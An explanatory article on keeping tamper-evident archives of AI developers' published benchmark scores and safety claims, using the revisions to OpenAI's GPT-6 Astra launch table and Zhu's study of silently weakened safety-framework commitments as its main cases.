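# Tamper-evident archiving of AI developers' benchmark results and safety claims

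## What AI developers publish and what an archive must prove

Tamper-evident archiving of AI developers' claims is the practice of keeping copies of what these companies publish about their models, mostly test results and statements about safety, so that outsiders can detect any later change to the copies. Developers publish most of these claims on their own websites, where they can rewrite or delete a page without telling anyone. Some do. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared successive copies of one launch announcement and found that several scores had changed within hours. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that developers' accounts of changes to their safety policies leave out many of the changes.

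Anyone who wants to hold a developer to an earlier text needs a copy that the developer does not control. Such copies usually come from a web archive, a service that captures web pages, stores them and lets people view them later. A capture is a copy of one page or file as the archive received it from one address at one time. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, runs the best-known web archive, the Wayback Machine, for the public. Whether a capture can settle an argument depends on what was captured and who could have interfered with it.

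### The kinds of publication

When a developer releases a model, it puts a launch post on its website, usually with a table that compares the model's test scores with those of its rivals. OpenAI's post *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the company's new flagship model in September 2026, has a forty-row table covering six models from three companies. Several rows report tests that OpenAI built and that no outsider can rerun. Customers and investors use these tables to choose between models, and Forlini adds that high rankings can help a company hire engineers.

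A system card is a long document describing one model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. "Model card" is an older name, often used for a shorter document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on attempts to bypass the model's restrictions through prompts, on hallucinations, on deception of users and on dangerous capabilities. It also includes results from outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute. System cards vary in format. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is on a separate site, the Deployment Safety Hub, which also has a PDF copy and a change log. The web version is split across more than a dozen addresses, so a capture of only the opening page would miss nearly all of the text.

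Specialists read these cards line by line and report their conclusions to a wider public. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, while the smaller Sol does not. This is a typical safety claim, a specific statement about a named model that has consequences under the developer's own rules.

Those rules are in a safety framework, the developer's policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. The titles differ (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, Frontier Safety Framework). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a document. Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could give a novice real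 help with a biological weapon, and all twelve include provisions for updating the policy. Zhu points out that regulators, auditors and the public consult the framework to find out what a developer has promised. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks on their own websites, where they can edit the text.

In a risk report, the developer applies such a policy to actual models, describing the dangers it examined, the evidence it gathered and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The distinction between risk reports and system cards is not strict. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google issued a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report for that model. Developers usually publish risk reports on their own sites too, and the main readers are regulators, auditors and outside safety researchers.

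Leaderboard entries differ in that a third party hosts them. The firm Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes as a scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite. Buyers and journalists treat such rankings as more neutral than a developer's own table, but the scores also change. OpenAI's launch table gives GPT-6 Astra 61.2 points on version 4.1.1 of the index, whereas the later entry in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives 57. By then the index had reached version 5, on which Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) also places Astra at 57. Because the two figures come from different versions of the index, the lower one is not evidence that the model got worse.

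The shortest form is a social media post by a company account or an executive. It sits on someone else's platform, its author can delete it at any time, and it may be the only information the public has for a while. Forlini reports that on the day of the Astra launch, OpenAI's X account posted the link at 3:32 p.m. and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted it at 3:50, while many readers who followed it still got an error message.

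### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers, and a score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model solved. The score depends on the test conditions as well as the model, so it means little without a record of those conditions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that a score reflects a particular measurement setup, made up of the checkpoint (a saved state of the model), the configuration, the harness and the grading method.

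The harness is the software, prompts and tools that surround a model during a test. Reasoning effort is a configuration setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much these two can change a score. ARC Prize is the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of small turn-based games that come without instructions. It tested the same model in two harnesses at six levels of effort. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

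| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6 Astra has twelve correct scores on ARC-AGI-3, between 17.5% and 99.9%. More reasoning effort does not always raise the score. In the Standard harness, the model did better with reasoning switched off than on the low setting.

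OpenAI's launch table lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. A footnote discloses that the higher figure came from a special harness, but the numbers were repeated without it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that the comparison had spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, and that the like-for-like figures were 62.7% and 7.8%. Compared scores can also cover different numbers of tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) noted that one score covered 122 tasks and the other 113, at different effort settings.

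A developer can replace the model behind a product name without changing the name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August and 3 October versions of ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI reports that the update cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%. A safety result for "ChatGPT's default model" from that autumn is therefore nearly useless without the version's date. The test setup matters too. OpenAI notes in the Astra launch post that it ran its tests in a research environment or through its programming interface, and that the ChatGPT most people use may give slightly different output. An archive therefore needs to keep each score with the model version, harness and reasoning effort, which developers often give in a footnote or a separate document.

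### What tamper-evident means

A record is tamper-evident if a person who checks it can detect any change made since it was created. The pop-up button on a jam jar lid works this way. Anyone can open the jar, but the raised button shows the next buyer that it has been opened.

"Tamper-proof" is a much stronger term than "tamper-evident" and means that nobody can alter the thing at all. Ordinary digital storage does not meet that standard, since whoever controls a disk can overwrite it. A backup protects against loss, but if the two copies later differ, the owner of both knows only that something happened, not which copy is the original.

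The usual tool for detecting changes to a file is a hash, a short value that a computer calculates from the file. Altering a single digit in the file gives a different value, and finding another file with the same value is infeasible in practice. Zhu stored a hash with every file in a collection of safety frameworks so that any reader can recalculate the value and compare. However, a keeper who can replace a file can also replace a hash stored next to it, so archivists combine hashes and deposit them with outsiders who date them.

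An archive can prove what a developer claimed, but not whether the claim is true. Checking whether a developer ran the tests it describes, or has the safeguards it promises, requires what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls deep, secure access to non-public information, such as the insides of models, governance records and interviews with staff. The paper calls for such audits because users, policymakers, investors and insurers cannot check these things from public documents. An archivist needs only the public page, and can start today without the developer's permission. Auditors can also use the archive, because they have to know exactly what a claim was before they can test it.

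### Five things a record may have to prove

In a dispute over an old page, the person relying on a capture may have to prove up to five things.

1. The content is unaltered. The file is the same, bit for bit, as when the archive received it. Archivists call this property fixity, and hashes serve to check it.
2. The content existed by a certain time. Proof of this kind usually takes the form of a trusted timestamp, a statement by a party other than the archive that a given hash existed by a given moment. It sets a latest possible date and leaves open when the page first went up or how long it stayed.
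3. The content came from the developer. Someone can forge a page, hash it and have it timestamped the same afternoon, and the result will be an unaltered, reliably dated forgery.
4. Nothing relevant is missing. This applies within a page, where a footnote may change the meaning of a number, and across the series of versions. Zhu took fourteen files from the Internet Archive and could not retrieve three further versions known to have existed.
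5. The claim refers to an identifiable model. For a score, that includes the harness and the effort setting.

Completeness is harder to prove than the other four. Those concern a file that somebody already has, and a file doesn't show whether other files are missing.

### Who might falsify the record

Suppose a company called Alder Labs launches a model named Heron 2 in March. In May, a dissatisfied customer posts a screenshot of the launch page showing a score of 81% on a coding benchmark. The live page shows 74%, and Alder insists it always has. A web archive holds a capture, dated March, that shows 81%.

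A bare screenshot can be challenged on all five proofs. The customer is the obvious suspect, since every common browser lets a user retype the text of a page on the screen before taking a picture of it. The screenshot therefore doesn't prove that the content is unaltered or that it came from Alder, and its only date is the one the customer writes above it. Even if the text is genuine, the customer may have cropped out a footnote about a special harness or a column heading that read "Heron 2 Pro", so the screenshot doesn't prove that the content is complete or which model it describes.

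Alder cannot alter the capture's content because it has no access to the archive's storage. But it can put the new figure under the old publication date, which confuses the proof of time, and it can deny that it ever published the 81% figure. It can threaten the record's completeness by blocking the archive's software from its site or asking for old captures to be removed. It can also move the name Heron 2 to a newer model version and then claim that Heron 2 scores 74%.

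The archive itself could also falsify records, a risk that people who defend archives tend to overlook. Its staff control both the files and their recorded dates. A dishonest employee could change a 7 to an 8, move a capture from May to March, delete captures that contradict the altered record, or invent a page that Alder never published. Readers must therefore trust the archive about content, time, origin and completeness unless an outside party holds evidence of what the archive had and when. The model's identity is less exposed because the archive only copies the name and settings Alder published, so an employee would have to alter the content to falsify them.

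An intruder may break into either the archive or Alder's own website. Inside the archive, the intruder can do whatever the dishonest employee could, and the honest staff may go on vouching for the altered file. A break-in at Alder's website is harder to deal with. If someone planted the 81% there for an hour in March, the archive's capture would be unaltered, correctly dated and from Alder's real address, but Alder would not have written it. Only the proof of origin would be in doubt, and a better archive could not remove that doubt. To remove it, Alder would have had to sign its genuine pages with a secret key that the intruder did not have.

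## When a benchmark result is revised

If Alder Labs' score falls from 81% to 74%, the test conditions may have changed, though a customer will suspect tampering. To find the cause, it helps to treat a benchmark claim as a record with eight fields: the score, the model version, the version of the test set (the tasks and the rule for marking them), the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of runs, who ran the test, and the date.

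The table below fills in that record for two rows of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. One is for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of unpublished, research-level maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The other is for OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench (June–August 2026) |
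|---|---|---|
| Score | 97.6% | 5.5% |
| Model version | Product name only | The version in the programming interface, Codex and ChatGPT Work; ChatGPT Chat has a slightly different one |
| Test set version | v2 | 20 flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser |
| Harness | Not stated | Not stated, except for a limit of 300 turns |
| Effort | Best score at any level; level not stated | Best score at any level; level not stated |
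| Number of runs | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who ran it | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Date | Published 3 September 2026; date of the run not stated | Published 3 September 2026; date of the run not stated |

Several fields are blank, and the rest of the post suggests how much they can matter. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The ExploitBench row also seems to involve repeated attempts. A single pass-or-fail run on 20 flaws can only produce a multiple of 5%, so 5.5% must be an average over several runs or include partial credit.

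Footnotes cover some of the other fields. OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction on FrontierCode, a coding test, telling it among other things not to create excessive test files. The scores for Claude Fable on ExploitGym, another hacking test, come from Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. For HealthBench Professional, a healthcare test, OpenAI ran Anthropic's Claude models itself and had its own GPT-5.4 grade the answers. Another tester using a different grader might well get different scores.

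Test versions can go out of date quickly. TNW notes that a new version of the Intelligence Index, with harder tasks, replaced the one behind Astra's launch-day score a day later. Anyone quoting Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score from OpenAI's post needs the date of the claim, because the post gave three different values in about thirty hours.

### The GPT-6 Astra launch post

OpenAI planned to publish the post at 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026. It published shortly after two, then took the post down, and almost two hours passed before most people could read it. Forlini reconstructed the afternoon's events from the Wayback Machine, which made five captures between 2:23 and 3:11 p.m. and a sixth at 5:20 p.m. She also had the draft OpenAI had sent to news organisations under embargo.

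| Result | Embargoed draft | 2:23 p.m., 3 Sept | 5:17 or 5:20 p.m., 3 Sept | Live page, 4 Sept | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | – | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate (lower is better) | – | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Sol, ExploitBench (June–August) | – | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | – | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
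| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | – | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83.0% |
| Astra, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | – | 56.6% | 58.1% | – | 58.1% |
| Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | – | 54.5% | 56.4% | – | 56.4% |
| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | – | 57.7% | 57.9% | – | 57.9% |
| Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 98.6% | – | – | 99.99% | 99.9% |

A dash means that no source gives a figure for that moment. Forlini gives 5:20 p.m. for the hallucination rates and 5:17 p.m. for FrontierMath, so there may have been two captures, or one of the times may be a mistake. She gives no time for the HealthBench and Terminal-Bench changes, but she counts five changed benchmarks in the 5:20 capture, and these two bring the number she describes to five. Franzen (2026), working from the advance launch materials for *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, independently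 reported the draft's 98.6% and the 97.6% for FrontierMath. Forlini's 99.99% is harder to confirm, because OpenAI's post has 99.9% even in a copy with different wording about where customers could get the model.

Some of the changes affected comparisons readers would care about. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics doubled, from 9.8 points to 19.6. Fable 5.1 also fell behind Sol, OpenAI's older model, which it had beaten in the early captures. Astra's hallucination rate went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth.

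OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of "a few percentage points" depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimate of available performance. This could explain most of the changes in the table, but it is less convincing for Fable 5.1's drop of almost ten points. Nearly all the FrontierMath figures fit a test of 41 problems (36 correct is 87.8%, and 32 is 78.0%), so the drop is probably four problems. Four answers could change on a second run, but OpenAI did not say that this had happened.

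It gave two conflicting explanations for Sol's ExploitBench score. It told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy, which would mean the higher score overstates what they get. It did go back, but its footnote in the later copy attributes the 5.5% to the 300-turn limit, which customers using the maximum setting would not face. That would mean the lower score understates what those customers get. The explanations could both be partly true if the two runs differed in more than one setting.

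OpenAI also changed its account of the takedown. It first blamed a bug in its publishing software, then an internet outage. Finally, it said it could not disclose the reason, but that it was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, were suspicious. They said that a company can quickly re-run tests under different conditions, and that better numbers help its marketing. They also complained that the system card gives barely any detail on the hallucination benchmark and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, a reader cannot tell how many answers account for the difference between 4.2% and 2%. Chen, the benchmark researcher at Snorkel AI, was less surprised, since the test setup often changes in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed about a test whenever they revise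 a score.

### What the captures establish

If the Wayback Machine recorded the page accurately, the captures prove that OpenAI's address served one set of figures at 3:11 p.m. and another by 5:20. They don't show exactly when the figures changed, or whether OpenAI changed them in one edit or several. They also don't show which field of the record changed, because a new number looks the same whether someone fixed a typing error, ran the test again or raised the effort setting.

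The captures also provide little evidence of motive. TNW concluded that the edits mostly favoured Astra, but a count of individual figures only weakly supports this. Four of the eight figures that had changed by 5:20 p.m. made Astra look better. These were its own hallucination and coding results and the reduced maths scores for Fable 5.1 and Sol. The other four favoured the models it was compared with, as both Claude models rose on HealthBench and Sol improved on hallucination and ExploitBench. TNW's conclusion is better supported if more prominent results are given more weight, because OpenAI highlights mathematics in its opening paragraph, while the Claude models each gained less than two points on a healthcare test.

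The reversals make a deliberate scheme less likely, though they don't rule one out. According to Forlini, separate research teams at OpenAI calculate the results and send them to a central team for publication. Under launch pressure, staff could easily mix up figures from different runs. But the arrangement is also compatible with Reuel and Hardy's suspicion that somebody re-ran tests looking for better numbers. To decide between the two explanations, an outsider would need OpenAI's own log of every test run, including those it didn't publish.

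In the later copy, five of the eight changed figures are back at their 2:23 p.m. values. Someone who compared only the first and last versions would therefore see small changes on two benchmarks and miss the temporary changes to the maths, hallucination and ExploitBench figures. An archive that captures a page once a day can easily miss figures that were up for an afternoon.

Translations of a post can also give different scores. OpenAI's English post gives Claude Fable 5 (not 5.1) a score of 87.8% on FrontierMath, while the Japanese and Filipino editions give 90.2%. None of the three has a note explaining the difference. An archivist who captures only the English address would miss the second figure.

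### Five kinds of revision

A correction replaces a number that was wrong under its own stated conditions, for instance because someone copied it into the wrong cell. OpenAI said it had made "fixes", but did not identify any particular change in the Astra table as this kind of error. The two figures for Fable 5 might differ because a correction reached only some editions, or just as easily because they come from two runs.

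In a re-run, the developer repeats the test under the same conditions. Astra's rise from 57.7% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench looks like the result of a re-run, and Forlini suggests it was, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. A re-run is harmless if the developer publishes the new result whatever it is, or averages all the runs. Publishing only the best run tends to inflate the score. If repeated runs scatter around a model's true average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five will typically be about 2.3 points above that average. A rival tested only once doesn't get this advantage, so the number of runs belongs in the record.

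A score can change because the same model was run under different settings. Sol's ExploitBench score is the clearest case, since OpenAI attributes the two values to different limits or levels of effort. The change from 98.6% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is probably another, because those are exactly ARC Prize's scores for max and high effort, respectively, in the Provider Adapter harness. OpenAI's stated rule is to report the highest score at any effort level, so the draft may have used the max-effort result before someone applied the rule. This is an inference, as OpenAI told Forlini only that adjustments between a draft and a final version are normal.

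Changes to a rival's figure need separate treatment because the developer gains if the rival looks worse. According to OpenAI's footnote, it ran HealthBench on the rival models itself, although Forlini writes that other companies' scores usually come from published leaderboards and that OpenAI does not run those tests. The upward revision of the two Claude scores was therefore a change in OpenAI's own measurements, not an update copied from Anthropic. The post doesn't give a source for Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score, which changed much more. An archivist can check such a number by capturing the rival's own announcement and the benchmark maker's leaderboard on the same day.

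A revision can also delete a result. OpenAI withdrew the whole post for part of the afternoon, but Forlini reports no individual row that disappeared between captures. Readers who see only the later page can't tell that a row is missing, so an earlier capture is often the only evidence that it existed. Deleting a result is different from never publishing it. For example, OpenAI leaves Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests and explains that the two models refuse most of the questions.

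A claim can also mislead without any revision. In 2025, Meta faced reports that it had boosted the scores of its Llama 4 model by testing an internal version instead of the one it released. Meta denied this. Yann LeCun, formerly its chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. If the reports were right, the model-version field was wrong, and daily captures of Meta's page would have shown the same number each time.

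### When the test itself changes

A developer's score can go out of date without any action by the developer if the benchmark's owner finds a mistake in the test. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and promised updated scores after a full human review. According to the same page, OpenAI supports the project financially or otherwise, which is another reason for a public record of how the test changed.

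The corrected FrontierMath set came out on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 147 problems corrected or removed: 123 corrected and 5 removed in Tiers 1 to 3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcement, reports that scores went up, that rankings stayed broadly the same, and that Epoch had produced v2 scores for some older models.

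A developer that published a FrontierMath v1 score in April 2026 was honestly reporting a result from a faulty test. If it later replaced that score with a v2 score but kept the label "FrontierMath", readers would see an improvement that the model had not made. Epoch avoided this on its own site by numbering the new version and keeping v1 available through a link. OpenAI also labels the score in its Astra table "v2", so readers can tell which version of the test was used.

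Changing the marking rule has a similar effect even if the tasks stay the same. When ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March, it reported that frontier AI scored 0.26%. The benchmark measures efficiency by comparing the number of moves a player needs on each level with a human baseline. According to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize later changed two parts of the calculation. The baseline had been the second-best human on each level, which one lucky player could set unreasonably high, so ARC Prize changed it to the median human. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a very efficient player could make up for one poor level.

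Suppose the second-best human needed 20 moves on a level and the median human needed 30. Under the old rule, ARC Prize compared a model's 40 moves with the 20. Under the new rule it compares them with the 30, so the model's score for that level rises. ARC Prize calls the overall effect marginal, at about half a percentage point for both humans and AI. That is marginal for a person scoring near 100%, but it would nearly triple the score of a model at 0.26%.

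The benchmark's paper, ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also has versions from before and after the change. The first came out in March, and a later one is dated 20 April, six days after the new rule. The abstract says frontier systems scored below 1% as of March, which is loose enough to be true under both rules. A citation for an exact score needs the version as well as the title, or a reader may look it up under the wrong rule.

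ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) is a good example of how to announce such a change. The 14 April entry gives the old and new baseline and cap, and links to the full method. It also lists games that changed, with the old and new version codes for each. Readers with an older result can use the entry to check whether that result still applies to the current test.

### Does a two-hour error need a notice?

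It is hard to say whether the change to the early Astra figures was a silent revision, meaning a material change that the developer's revision account does not identify. OpenAI shared the link only after the last of the early captures, and even then many readers could not open it, so few people can have seen the first version. One could argue that this version was a draft made public by accident for an hour or so, and that if a company had to announce every last-minute fix, the important ones would be hard to find.

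But the page was public, so the Wayback Machine and anyone else with the address could fetch it. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* also reports early numbers, 57.7% for Terminal-Bench and 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, and neither matches the later post. A reader who compares the two cannot tell which is right or why they differ. OpenAI also kept changing the hallucination and FrontierMath figures after the post was widely available, so a small readership cannot excuse those changes.

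Whether a revision needs a visible notice should therefore depend on whether it would alter a comparison a reader might make, not on how many people saw the first figure. Astra's extra 0.2 points on Terminal-Bench would not, so a line in a changelog is enough. Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8% to 78% put it behind a model it had previously beaten, so it needed a visible notice even if the first figure had been up for only an hour. OpenAI's later copy has no such notice. The ExploitBench footnote comes closest, but it includes only the 11.5% result and not the fact that the table had once shown it.

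A one-sentence notice would be enough: "Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) changed from 87.8% to 78% at 5:15 p.m. on 3 September because we used a different run." The time and reason in this example are invented, and outsiders could not recover the real ones from the captures.

OpenAI never published the embargoed draft, so it owed an explanation for the edit only to the reporters who were preparing articles from the draft. Franzen's article appeared at 2 p.m. Eastern, the planned launch time, with the 98.6% figure. A short email about the new figure would have let him correct it.

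## When a safety document is revised

Changes to a safety framework are harder to assess than changes to a benchmark score, which is a single number that can be compared across two captures. A framework can run to dozens of pages, and its developer can rewrite half of them without altering a promise. Replacing "will" with "may" is enough to alter one. Anyone who compares two versions has to find the differences and then decide which of them change what the developer is bound to do.

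### Material changes and silent revisions

The most detailed attempt to do this is *Silent Revision*, in which Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, compares successive versions of developers' frameworks. The unit of the comparison is the commitment, a statement in which a developer binds itself to some practice, however weakly. A change to a commitment is material if it alters at least one of six things:

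- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strongly it binds the developer
- how much the developer will disclose
- what has to happen after a given test result

Rewording that leaves all six alone is not material, and neither is renumbering or moving a passage to another chapter.

Some of the rules for applying this resemble legal interpretation. "We test every model" binds as strongly as "we will test every model", because in a policy the present tense describes a standing practice. "We aim to test" is weaker, and "we may test" is weaker still. If a developer promises to test for severe risks "including cyberattacks" and later drops the word "cyberattacks", the change is material. The same deletion from "for example, cyberattacks" is not material, because an example only illustrates the rule. Developers may not choose between "including"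 and "for example" that carefully, so some of these decisions are open to dispute.

A material change is also a silent revision if the developer's revision account leaves it out. The account is whatever the developer itself has published about the change, so a post an employee makes in a personal capacity doesn't count. The examples below, all from Zhu's collection, show how silent revisions differ from other changes.

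| Kind of change | Example | What the developer's account contains |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | A developer renumbers its capability levels and keeps their force and scope | Nothing needed |
| Announced weakening | Meta's rule for a high-risk model goes from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | Both phrases, in the changelog |
| Partly announced weakening | Microsoft's promised review of its framework goes from every six months to every twelve | "Adjusting the update cadence", with no direction |
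| Silent weakening | OpenAI's promise to keep enabling outside research and government access becomes a discretionary clause | Nothing in any of twelve changelog items |
| Silent relocation | Anthropic's commitments on security audits move to a separate compliance document | Nothing that connects the two documents |

Zhu counts moving a commitment as a material change when it survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Even if the promise still exists, a reader of the framework would think it had been dropped, and the developer can edit or withdraw the companion document separately.

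Readers may still notice a change that a changelog omits. Under a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 framework, fine-tuned versions of a lower-risk model ordinarily need no additional safety measures, and Zhu found no mention of this in the changelog. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, immediately noticed what seems to be the same change. Fortune (2025) reported his complaint that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, although he was glad that it had updated the framework at all. Adler knew the old text well, but most readers would have had to compare the two versions to notice the change.

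A weaker text also doesn't prove weaker practice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI and Google DeepMind had made some commitments vaguer or weaker without a clear justification. They point out that a company might tighten its internal procedures while simplifying the public document, or might have learned that the original promise was badly calibrated. Without a changelog that gives reasons, outsiders can hardly tell these cases from a company simply backing away from its commitments.

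### How Zhu traced the changes

Twelve developers each published a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and Zhu set out to collect every public version. The collection contains 43 framework files and nine companion documents, along with anything the developers published about their changes. Seven of the twelve had issued at least two labelled versions, giving nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of those pairs in full.

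For each commitment in the older version, the coder finds the passage in the newer one that covers the same thing and records whether the developer has retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. A commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened. The coder then searches the newer version for commitments that weren't in the older one. This process produced 710 coded commitments.

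Each material change also gets a code for how well the developer announced it. The test is whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account names the commitment or its general class but gives no direction or substance, the change is partially announced. Otherwise it is silent. Zhu calculates two rates from these codes:

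strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose the imaginary Alder Labs makes four material changes to its framework. It will run its biological-risk tests every six months instead of every three. Its own staff will run them instead of an outside laboratory. The framework used to say that the company "will pause" training after a failed test, and now says that it "may pause". The company also promises to publish a summary of each test. The changelog has two lines: "We now publish a summary of each test" and "We updated our testing schedule."

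The new summary is an announced change. The longer interval is partially announced, since the changelog mentions the schedule but not that tests will be less frequent. The other two changes are silent. Alder's strict rate is therefore 3 ÷ 4, or 75%, and its lenient rate is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%.

### How much the accounts leave out

Eight of the twelve traced revisions came with some account from the developer. Those eight contain 392 material changes, of which developers fully announced 140, partially announced 134 and left out 118. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is 64% (95% confidence interval 59 to 69%). The lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out, is 30% (26 to 35%).

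The gap between the two rates consists of changes that a developer mentioned but did not fully describe. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The next version replaced "2020-2024 rates" with "historical rates" and dropped the factor of two. DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, so a reader would know to check them but would have little reason to expect that a number had been removed.

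Anthropic has weakened its commitment to pause at least twice, but clearly announced only one of the changes. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever its safety procedures could not keep up with its models. Version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of the change in the changelog. When version 3.0 dropped the remaining promises to pause unilaterally, Anthropic explained the decision at length.

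Zhu counts 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions. In 230 of them, or 75% (70 to 80%), the developer weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share is 70% without the commitments that changed in both directions. Dropping any one developer leaves the share between 67 and 78%.

The 75% excludes 173 commitments that developers added, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision alone, so it doesn't show how much the frameworks weakened as a whole. With the additions included, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all material changes. Neither figure accounts for the importance of each commitment, and an added one may matter more or less than a removed one.

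### Four forms of revision account

Zhu sorts revisions into four groups by how the developer accounts for the changes. A redline is a marked-up copy of the document that shows every insertion and deletion. An itemised account lists individual changes, and a narrative account describes the revision in prose, usually in an announcement post. Revisions in the fourth group have no account.

| Form of account | Revisions | Traced in the main study | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
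|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redline | 5 (all Anthropic) | 0 | 0% by definition | 0% by definition |
| Itemised | 6 | 5 | 61% | 29% |
| Narrative | 4 | 3 | 70% | 32% |
| None | 4 (all xAI) | 4 | Undefined | Undefined |

The difference in how informative narrative and itemised revisions are is small and could easily be due to chance. Zhu reassigned the labels "narrative" and "itemised" to the eight revisions in every possible way, and a gap at least as large appeared in 13% of the arrangements.

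Long accounts are not clearly better either. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy, a revision that Stelling and colleagues single out for its extensive public reasoning. Yet 58 of its 86 material changes are silent on the strict reading, and 27 on the lenient one. For example, the account doesn't mention that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 is 358 words long and lists six changes, but its rate of silent changes on the strict reading, 48%, is the lowest of the eight. Anthropic's account explained the reasons for the revision far better, though DeepMind's gave readers a somewhat better idea of what had changed.

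Zhu concludes that the number of separate items matters more than the number of words. The rank correlation with the strict rate is −0.58 for items and −0.24 for length. This is weak evidence, because with only eight revisions a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 in size to pass the usual test of significance. The correlation with items also shrinks to −0.13 when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of material changes, which seems the fairer comparison, since a developer that changed more has more to list.

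Redlines have a silent-change rate of zero because they show every change. To check this in practice, Zhu traced one redlined revision, Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline marks all five. Without it, two of the five would count as silent on the strict reading, despite the changelog and version history published with it.

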